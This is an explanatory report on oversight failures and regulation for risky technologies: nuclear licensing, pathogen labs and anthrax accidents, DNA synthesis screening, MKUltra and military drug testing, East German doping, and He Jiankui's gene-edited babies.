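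The NRC remains the outside check before a company can sell electricity from such a design. In 2025 a member of the administration's cost-cutting team told the agency's leaders to "rubber stamp" reactors that other departments had tested, according to three people quoted in Camacho and Behr's *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (2025). The rule the NRC completed in October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants can use the departments' test data, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

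How well the NRC checks those claims will depend on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The two Democrats who wrote to Nieh in September asked him what evidence would persuade the agency to restore a safety requirement it had removed.

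## Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

A nuclear reactor is hard to hide, but a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. This has helped a state conceal a huge weapons programme and let at least one private laboratory operate without any regulator's knowledge.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did make them, but it also developed biological weapons for the Defence Ministry. By the 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments knew little about it until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

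The military also had its own laboratories. One of them, Compound 19, was in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people in the Urals. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in the city died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals or their products. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the story reached Western newspapers, US intelligence analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and evidence that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. This evidence suggested an accident but couldn't prove one.

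Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so outsiders had little to check it against. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, combined several kinds of evidence:

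- **Autopsies.** Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes out of official hands. The damage was concentrated in the chest, which meant that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them.
- **Locations.** The team interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead to find out where each person had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
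- **Animals.** Livestock had died of anthrax in villages further south, along the same line.
- **Weather.** Wind records showed that a northerly wind had blown along this line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

People fell ill in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had already admitted as Russia's president in 1992 that the military was responsible, but he gave few details. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, but he did not work at the compound, so his account is second-hand. He also thought that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city, which nobody can check.

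The Soviet state ran the laboratory, investigated the accident and controlled the newspapers, so no official body had both the independence and the power to contradict the false explanation, which lasted about 13 years. The evidence against it came largely from two doctors who disobeyed the authorities and from families who remembered where their relatives had been.

### Live anthrax from the CDC and Dugway

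American government laboratories have had more outside scrutiny, but they have also made serious mistakes with anthrax. In June 2014 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, checked a sample for growth for only 24 hours, and sent the material to other CDC laboratories in Atlanta. Staff there believed the bacteria were dead and worked without the usual protection. A problem with a steriliser delayed the destruction of the test plates, and about a week later a scientist noticed bacteria growing on one. More than 80 employees might have been exposed. Many took antibiotics, and nobody became ill.

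The agency had no approved written procedure for the work, and it had also sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. It closed the laboratory, stopped transfers from its high-security laboratories and reassigned the laboratory's head, who later resigned. Its review also found that a CDC influenza laboratory had sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. The laboratory's staff learned of this in May, but the agency's director didn't hear about it until July.

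The Army made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, irradiated anthrax to kill it and shipped it to laboratories that were developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered live bacteria in its sample and told the CDC. Investigators then found live anthrax in 17 of the 33 batches they tested at Dugway. The shipments had gone on for more than a decade. By late 2015 the Pentagon had counted nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, that had received suspect material directly or from another laboratory. Some people took antibiotics as a precaution, but again nobody fell ill.

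The irradiation didn't always work, and Dugway tested only a small part of each batch for surviving spores. If ten live spores remained and staff tested 5% of the material, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A clean result was therefore weak evidence that a batch was dead, and years of clean results may have made the staff overconfident.

The Pentagon stopped the shipments and later suspended work at the laboratories involved. An Army investigation recommended holding 12 people accountable, including a former commander of Dugway who had since become a general. GAO later identified 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous pathogens completely. The federal programme that regulates such pathogens had initially identified only 10 of these cases. The CDC's accident should have prompted every laboratory to check its methods, but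 Dugway continued to ship live anthrax for almost another year.

Containment rules do little to stop someone whose job includes handling the pathogen. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators, killing five people in the most lethal biological attack in modern American history. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory in Maryland as part of the government's biological defence programme and had helped with the investigation. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, so the case against him is strong but unproven.

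### Rules that scientists wrote for themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to put off the most dangerous ones.

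The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into its 1976 Guidelines. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review experiments, and the committees now include people from outside the institution. NIH relaxed many of the rules as evidence accumulated that most recombinant DNA work was safer than people had feared.

The Guidelines are a condition of funding, not a general law. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research has to apply them to all its work of this kind, including privately funded projects, or risk losing its grants. A company without federal money can follow them voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed laws in the late 1970s that would have covered everyone, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make the Guidelines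 binding on every laboratory in the city in 1977, and Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

Asilomar is the usual model for scientific self-governance, and people still cite it in debates such as the one over editing human embryos. It worked partly because the scientists involved were few, published their results and mostly depended on public grants. None of this was true of Biopreparat, which was expanding during the same years. NIH both paid for the research and supervised its safety. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

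### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian city of Reedley, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found people working in an unlicensed laboratory. County and state officials inspected it with a warrant in March 2023 and found about a thousand laboratory mice and many containers of biological material, some labelled as HIV, malaria or other infectious diseases. The public learned of the laboratory that summer. The company, Prestige Biotech, sold medical test kits. Federal prosecutors later charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran it, over the kits and over false statements to regulators.

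No federal agency was responsible for finding this laboratory. US law requires anyone who holds "select agents" (a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins) to register and accept inspections, whoever funds the work. But a private laboratory that handles other pathogens may not need a federal biosafety licence. The CDC found no select agents at Reedley, but it didn't test the samples. A congressional committee criticised it for relying on labels, because some containers were unlabelled or labelled in code. The CDC's legal powers were limited, but its approach meant that nobody established what all the containers held before local officials destroyed them.

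Federal agents have since found another illegal laboratory, this one near Las Vegas (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Neither discovery shows how common such laboratories are. The one in Reedley was found because of a hose, so inspectors may not know about any others.

### Why DNA companies screen their customers

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which drew attention to the possibility that customers might order DNA for other dangerous pathogens. Companies now try to identify dangerous orders before filling them.

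To screen an order, the company verifies who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. It also compares the requested sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If software flags the order, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer about the intended use before the company decides whether to fill it. Under the industry's protocol, companies keep records for eight years.

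Fear of misuse was one reason companies began screening DNA orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes several others. A 2004 law against making smallpox virus carried a minimum sentence of 25 years, and companies worried that they might unknowingly help someone break it. They also wanted to influence any future regulation. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which showed how much one company's mistake could embarrass all the others. Nuclear reactor owners had a similar worry after Three Mile Island.

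In 2009, two of the largest gene synthesis companies proposed a faster and cheaper screening system with no human review. Others criticised it as less thorough, and its supporters withdrew it within months. That November the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires expert review. The government issued guidance in 2010, but it was also voluntary. Peer pressure raised standards in this case, which Responsible Care had largely failed to do for pollution in the chemical industry.

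According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, but it has no power over companies that don't join. Researchers contacted 56 organisations for Kane and Parker's *Screening State of Play* (2024) and got full answers from 18, including 14 consortium members. Most of the established members said that screening had a noticeable cost, often in staff time, though many thought it reasonable given the harm that making something dangerous could cause. Companies that neglect screening were probably less willing to be interviewed, so the industry as a whole may be less careful than these answers suggest.

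Screening becomes harder for companies to afford as DNA gets cheaper. Drawing on experience at Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer, Diggans and Leproust (2019) wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that screening costs stay fairly constant while the price of DNA falls. A $10 screening cost, for example, adds 2% to a $500 order but 10% to a $100 one. A competitor that skips screening can undercut a company that screens by that amount, and the customer receives the same DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) made the same point about the market as a whole. In terms of Hart and colleagues' model, the company that skips screening keeps the savings while the public bears almost all of the risk.

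Some companies have therefore asked for regulation. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, called the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and complained that companies that don't screen may win the orders that others turn down. GEN's *Open Letter* of June 2026, from researchers, security experts and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening. Established companies would gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench them. That is a reason to make compliance affordable for small companies, but it doesn't weaken the case for covering every company.

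### American policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society, until officials wrote a new policy. The order also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 framework that required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. Both tasks took more than a year.

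The research policy came first, on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments with any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the work could have serious consequences for society. Earlier rules had relied more on lists of pathogens and on extra review. The ban also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. It mostly excludes purely computational work.

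Research that might produce one of these outcomes has to pass several checks:

1. The lead scientist assesses the project and signs a statement about the risk.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution helps to analyse the risks and benefits and to write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A single federal review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
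4. The funding agency decides.

If a funded project unexpectedly turns into banned research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise or report it, both the scientist and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no such risk.

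The review body is better than leaving each funding agency to judge the projects it wants to support. But the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations, so it can't stop an agency from going ahead. It has to publish an annual report, which could show whether agencies repeatedly ignore its advice, unless officials withhold the details on security grounds.

Scientists objected mainly to the vague wording. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that it would confuse researchers about what the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. About 40 projects suspended in 2025 were to stay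 suspended for the time being, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Because it could lose funding for five years, a cautious university might avoid useful experiments that only come close to what the policy restricts.

The policy places weaker limits on privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must look for risky research paid for by others and report it to the government every year, but the policy doesn't ban that research. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though not doing so could count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government acknowledged that stopping all such research would take a new law, and it left privately funded work to a group of officials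 from several agencies.

The DNA policy followed on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and test the screening systems, so companies' own assurances will no longer be enough. Suppliers must verify customers and report orders that remain suspicious. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

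The requirements take full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Federally funded scientists buy a lot of DNA, so many suppliers, including foreign ones, will want certification. But a supplier that sells only to private customers still has little financial reason to screen.

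The European Commission has proposed a law that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. In the United States, bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address DNA screening, and the Senate bill would require screening for private customers too. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027.

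## State programmes to alter human performance

In a project called MKUltra, the CIA gave people drugs in an effort to make prisoners talk. East Germany doped its athletes to help them win, and the US military gave soldiers unapproved drugs in the Gulf War of 1990–91 to help them survive an attack. Only the East German programme was plainly human enhancement, but in all three, officials decided which drugs people were given and told them little about it. Those people had little chance of winning damages afterwards.

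### MKUltra

In the early 1950s American officials feared that communist governments had learned to control prisoners with drugs, and the CIA heard that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, concluded that the CIA's research began as a defence but that this purpose "soon became secondary" (reprinted in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification*, 1977). The CIA wanted drugs that would make people talk, discredit them or plant suggestions in their minds. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist in charge, wanted a method that worked even if the subject didn't think he was receiving medical care, according to secret testimony from 1975 quoted by the National Security Archive (2026).

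The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, approved MKUltra on 13 April 1953. Richard Helms, who proposed it and later became director, arranged for 6% of the technical division's research budget to bypass ordinary contracts, because a contract would have revealed the government's interest. Foundations passed the money on and hid its source. Eighty institutions appear in the surviving records, including 44 colleges or universities and 3 prisons, and most of the people and institutions involved didn't know the CIA was paying. At Georgetown University, according to the National Security Archive (2024), the CIA gained a secret base in a new hospital building and a supply of patients and students for experiments.

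Some subjects had volunteered, but only in a limited sense. At a federal prison for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, inmates signed a general consent form, took hallucinogens and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, partly with CIA money, subjected patients who had come for ordinary treatment to long periods of drugged sleep, electroshocks and messages repeated over and over.

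The subjects in New York and San Francisco didn't know they were in an experiment. Federal narcotics agents working for the CIA met them in bars, took them to apartments and slipped LSD into their food or drink, sometimes while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor was present. Some subjects were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. The agents learned little, because they weren't scientists and rarely saw the subjects after the first few hours.

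Frank Olson was a civilian scientist who worked on biological weapons for the Army. On 19 November 1953, at a work retreat in Maryland, Gottlieb and his deputy Robert Lashbrook put LSD in the liqueur served to Olson and several colleagues, and told them roughly twenty minutes after they had finished it. Olson became paranoid and depressed. Lashbrook took him to New York to see an allergist who had no psychiatric degree but knew about LSD and had CIA clearance. Early on 28 November, Olson fell to his death from the tenth-floor hotel room he shared with Lashbrook. The authorities ruled it a suicide, which members of his family dispute. The CIA helped the family get death benefits but didn't tell them about the LSD, which they learned of only in 1975. Dulles sent the responsible officials critical letters, with an assurance that these were not reprimands and would not go on their files.

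The secret tests went on for another ten years. The CIA had waived its normal checks for its most sensitive projects, so those projects got less scrutiny than routine ones. Its general counsel had called the failure to take precautions with Olson "culpable negligence", but nobody told him about the later tests until the 1970s. The agency's inspector general surveyed the technical division in 1957 and missed the tests. One of his inspectors came across them by accident in 1963, and the CIA suspended them that year. Helms wanted to resume them, arguing that the tests had to be realistic and that real targets wouldn't know they had been drugged either. The inspector general's office was able to stop the tests once it knew about them, but others in the CIA had kept them secret from it for a decade.

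In January 1973 Helms, who was about to leave the agency, had Gottlieb destroy the MKUltra files. Helms later said they wanted to spare outside collaborators from questions and embarrassment. Newspapers and official inquiries exposed the project in 1975. In 1976 President Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their informed consent, and later presidents kept similar rules. In 1977 a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven boxes of financial papers that had survived because someone had misfiled them. The Senate held new hearings, but investigators could not use the vouchers to identify strangers whom agents had met in bars.

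Sidney Wolfe, a doctor at the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked the CIA for the names of the MKUltra researchers and institutions. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold them. At a House hearing in June 2026, the journalist Tom O'Neill complained that Congress had promised in 1977 to identify, compensate and treat the victims, and that "None of that ever happened" (O'Neill (2026), in *Statement for the Record*). He was broadly right about the people drugged in the apartments, though some other victims received money. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said the CIA was working to declassify newly discovered MKUltra documents (Cathell (2026), in *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents*). The missing files have also left room for speculation. The day before the hearing, the National Security Archive argued that vaccines were only a minor part of the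 story.

### The Feres doctrine and the Army's LSD tests

The Army gave LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers who had volunteered for chemical warfare experiments. The consent forms didn't mention LSD or its psychological risks. Volunteers for later tests of LSD's intelligence uses also signed a secrecy pledge, enforceable under military law, which might have stopped a sick man from telling a doctor what he had taken. In 1961 Army interrogators in Europe gave LSD to an American soldier who had confessed to stealing classified documents. He hadn't volunteered and didn't know about the drug. When he reacted badly, the interrogators threatened to make his condition permanent.

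Soldiers had almost no chance of suing over such treatment. In *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that service members can't sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries "incident to service". James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing, and the Army secretly gave him LSD. He had hallucinations and memory loss, and his marriage eventually broke down. He found out about the LSD in 1975, when the Army asked him to join a follow-up study. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987) the Court ruled by five votes to four that he couldn't seek damages for a violation of his constitutional rights either.

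| Person | Status | What happened | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Blauer | Civilian patient | Died in 1953 after doctors under an Army contract injected him with a mescaline derivative | A judge awarded his estate about $700,000 in 1987 |
| Frank Olson | Civilian Army employee | Died in 1953 after the CIA gave him LSD | Congress voted his family $750,000 in 1976 |
| James Thornwell | Soldier | Army interrogation under LSD, 1961 | Congress voted him $625,000 in 1980 |
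| James Stanley | Soldier | Secret Army LSD test, 1958 | Arbitrators awarded him about $400,000 in 1996, under a special law |
| A group of Cameron's patients | Canadian civilians | Psychiatric experiments in Montreal | The CIA settled for a total of $750,000 in 1988 |

Blauer's family won in court the same year that Stanley lost. Blauer's death made the harm easier to prove, but Stanley never got to argue harm because he had been serving in the military. The two soldiers needed Congress to pass laws specifically for them. Canada later paid C$100,000 each to 77 of Cameron's former patients. The writer Stephen Kinzer cited Canada's efforts as a model at the 2026 hearing, according to Brown University's *Stephen Kinzer testifies on CIA MKULTRA program before House task force*.

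Defenders of the Feres doctrine argue that lawsuits would let judges second-guess orders and set soldiers against their officers in court, and that injured service members can already get benefits without proving fault. This argument makes sense for decisions in battle, but it is much weaker for a secret drug test on a base in Maryland. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in her *Stanley* dissent that such conduct could not be part of the military's mission. Since 2019 service members have been able to file claims for malpractice at military hospitals, but the Defense Department decides these claims itself. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined another request to reconsider Feres.

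### East Germany's State Plan 14.25

East German sports officials were already giving athletes steroids in the 1960s. In 1974 the ruling party's leadership approved the secret State Plan 14.25, which put the practice under central control. Manfred Ewald, head of the national sports federation, ran it, and Manfred Höppner, a senior sports doctor, organised the drugs. The historian Arnd Krüger describes doping as serving the state's political interests, since medals brought prestige to a small country that wanted recognition. Foreign drug tests were also improving, which made amateurish doping risky. The plan covered some 15,000 athletes, including minors, according to the Iron Curtain Project's *How East and West Germany abused and drained their athletes*.

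The main drug was Oral-Turinabol, a synthetic male hormone made by the state-owned company Jenapharm. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) found that hundreds of doctors and scientists took part from 1966 on and that they also used unapproved drugs. The programme focused particularly on women and girls, because male hormones improved their performance most. Coaches handed out the pills, often describing them as vitamins. Werner Franke told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that young athletes "just were told to take one blue one, one yellow one and so forth". Some girls' voices deepened permanently, and other athletes suffered liver damage or gynaecological problems.

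Unlike the CIA, the East Germans kept careful records, because they wanted to find the dose that worked best. Doctors wrote secret dissertations on the results, and according to the files, one world-record long jumper received 835 milligrams a year. Höppner reported on the programme and its side effects to the Stasi, the secret police, so the state knew that it was harming children and continued.

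No one in East Germany had both the independence and the power to stop the state's doping programme. A laboratory at Kreischa, which the International Olympic Committee had accredited to detect doping, tested athletes before they travelled, and those who would have failed tests abroad stayed at home. Children couldn't refuse hormones because they thought they were taking vitamins. Adults who suspected doping risked losing their place in a system that controlled their training, education and foreign travel if they objected. Henner Misersky, a cross-country skiing coach, lost his job in 1985 after he refused to dope his skiers, including his daughter.

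Officials destroyed many papers as East Germany collapsed. But Franke, a West German biologist, and his wife, Brigitte Berendonk, found some of the dissertations at a military medical academy. Berendonk, a former discus thrower who had left East Germany as a teenager, published the evidence in a 1991 book, and Stasi files later added more.

In July 2000 a Berlin court convicted Ewald and Höppner of being accessories to bodily harm and gave them suspended sentences of 22 and 18 months. Prosecutors had little time left, because the limitation period for most such crimes ended that October. A 2002 law gave 194 former athletes about €10,400 each. In 2006 Jenapharm, by then privately owned, and the German sports confederation agreed to pay 167 people €9,250 each. A second law in 2016 offered €10,500 each to those who had missed the first fund. In 2024 Germany's highest administrative court ruled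 that doping victims did not qualify for rehabilitation, which can lead to further benefits, under the law on East German administrative injustice.

These were small sums for lifelong damage, far below what the American victims in the table received. But the German courts convicted the people at the top, whereas nobody was convicted over MKUltra. This was probably because the East German records survived and the state that had run the programme no longer existed, so the government that held the files had little reason to protect it.

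### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

When the United States sent troops to the Gulf in 1990, commanders expected Iraq to use chemical weapons, as it had against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and thought it might also use biological ones. They wanted to protect troops with two drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for this purpose. One was a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that causes paralysis. The other was pyridostigmine bromide (PB), which doctors had prescribed for a muscle disease since the 1950s.

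Nerve agents kill by permanently disabling an enzyme that nerves need. PB binds to some of this enzyme first, blocking the nerve agent, and later releases it. Soldiers have to take PB before an attack and other antidotes after it. Exposing volunteers to nerve agents would have been unethical, so the evidence that PB worked had to come from animals. Because the drugs were unapproved for this purpose, the law normally required each soldier's informed consent.

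The Pentagon argued that consent was not feasible in combat. A soldier who refused a pill and then collapsed would need rescuing, which could endanger the unit and its mission, and a commander couldn't excuse everyone who refused. Soldiers already have to accept approved vaccines and obey orders that may get them killed. The Pentagon also said it was using the drugs for treatment, not research.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on facts that nobody knew well. Suppose a pill seriously harms 1 soldier in 1,000 and cuts the risk of dying in a gas attack by 50 percentage points. If the harm is as bad as death, the pill is worth taking only when the chance of being gassed is above 1 in 500. A commander with reliable figures could defend an order to take it. A commander without them is asking soldiers to trust an institution that they can't leave or sue. Calling consent "not feasible"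 was also a stretch, since officers could have asked soldiers before the fighting began but feared that some would say no.

The FDA agreed to the request on 21 December 1990. Its rule, described in Rettig's *Military Use of Drugs Not Yet Approved by the FDA*, let the agency's head waive consent for particular drugs in military operations. The FDA granted waivers for both drugs in early January, on condition that the military give troops information about them. According to Public Citizen, which helped a service member sue, the appeals court held that the rule was within the FDA's authority. About 250,000 troops took at least some PB, and about 8,000 received the vaccine, which commanders in the Gulf eventually decided to make voluntary.

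Reviews after the war found that the military had kept poor records and collected too little data, and that many troops never got the promised information. Wolfe accused the Pentagon of having "flagrantly violated" its agreements with the FDA (Wolfe, in *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*). PB may also have been the wrong drug, because it helps mainly against soman, a nerve agent that UN inspectors never found in Iraq's stockpiles. Iraq didn't attack the troops with any nerve agents.

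Between a quarter and a third of the nearly 700,000 American Gulf War veterans have developed chronic fatigue, pain, memory trouble and similar symptoms. In 2008 a federal advisory committee blamed PB and pesticides. Panels of the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, thought the evidence too weak to say whether PB caused lasting harm. Researchers had to ask veterans years later how many pills they had taken, and ill veterans may remember this differently from healthy ones. PB remains a plausible cause of some of the illness, and proper records of doses in 1991 might have settled the question.

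In 1998 Congress took the power to waive consent away from the FDA. Only the president can now waive it when the military gives troops an unapproved drug for a particular operation, and the waiver must be in writing. The FDA revoked its 1990 rule in 1999 after reviewing what had happened in the Gulf. In 2003 it approved PB as a defence against soman on the basis of animal studies, so the military no longer needs a waiver to use PB for that purpose.

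The new law soon helped soldiers. The Pentagon was vaccinating troops against anthrax, and those who refused risked punishment. Six people subject to the order sued, and in 2003 and 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax and the president had not signed a waiver. Compulsory vaccination resumed after the FDA approved that use. The Feres doctrine bars claims for damages, but it didn't prevent the judge from halting an unlawful order. That remedy only helps soldiers who know what they are being given, so it would not have helped Stanley, who didn't know.

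### Consent and enhancement in today's military

PB and the vaccines were meant to protect soldiers, not enhance them, but enhancement raises much the same problem of consent, because a superior still wants a healthy subordinate to take a drug for the sake of the mission. The case for compulsion is, if anything, weaker for enhancement, since a protective drug shields the soldier from a danger, while a drug that keeps him awake for a third night may mostly benefit his commander.

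US law now forbids the Defense Department from paying for experiments on people without their informed consent. The Secretary of Defense can make an exception for a medical product that the forces need and that may directly benefit the subject. An ethics board has to review the research. The department's rules bar superiors from influencing a soldier's decision to take part and from attending recruitment sessions. When researchers recruit soldiers in groups for riskier studies, an independent ombudsman must attend to check that participation is voluntary.

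These protections apply to research, and the presidential waiver applies to unapproved drugs. Neither covers a commander who wants troops to take an approved drug to perform better. In the early 2000s the US Air Force offered amphetamines to pilots on long missions. Its consent form described taking them as voluntary but allowed commanders to declare pilots unfit for the mission if they declined, so few pilots would regard the choice as free.

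Published military research on enhancement is more modest than talk of super-soldiers suggests. In an Army-funded trial reported in 2019, male volunteers exercised hard for four weeks on too little food. Those who received testosterone gained lean body mass but no extra leg strength. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, sought proposals for engineered red blood cells that could safely alter how the body works. Withdrawing consent may be much harder for a soldier with altered cells in the bloodstream than for one who can stop taking a pill.

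## Private companies in human enhancement

The Army secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a soldier, so he couldn't refuse it, and the Supreme Court later barred him from suing. A company's customers can usually refuse a product and sue if it harms them. This should give them more protection than soldiers have, as long as the company tells them the truth and courts have jurisdiction over it. But the need for investors may tempt enhancement companies to mislead customers, and these companies can move to countries with looser rules.

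### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist, was an associate professor at a public university in Shenzhen and had founded a private company that made gene-sequencing machines. In 2017 he began recruiting couples for an experiment with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He planned to disable a gene in their embryos so that the children would resist HIV and could pass the change on to their own children. Eight couples joined and one dropped out, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the experiment offered the children little benefit. But Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the couples had a strong reason to join.

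The consent form called the experiment an "AIDS vaccine development project". It offered each couple treatment worth about $40,000 and disclaimed responsibility for unintended changes to a child's DNA. Couples who withdrew after an embryo transfer had to repay the costs.

A private hospital's ethics committee had supposedly approved the gene-editing work, but the hospital denied approving it. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*, said the team had forged the ethics papers. The team also passed off other people's blood as the fathers' to pass HIV tests, so some of the doctors didn't know what they were helping with.

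The university said that He Jiankui was on unpaid leave and that it knew nothing about the project. Official investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself, although some trial documents named public funders. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some told him they disapproved, but none made the plans public. Peer pressure had worked after Asilomar, but it did not stop He Jiankui, who hid his plans from most of his peers.

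In November 2018, a journalist found the registration documents for He Jiankui's gene-editing clinical trial, after a woman had already given birth to twin girls. A third child was born in 2019. Chinese investigators found that the researchers had "deliberately evaded oversight", according to The Independent. In December 2019, after a secret trial, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. He was also fined 3 million yuan (about $430,000) and banned from reproductive medicine for life, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019). The court found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules "in seeking fame and wealth", according to European Scientist's *Chinese scientists who gene edited babies jailed for three years*.

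China's guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has since vowed to resume work on gene-edited babies, according to Stein (2025).

### American embryo-editing companies

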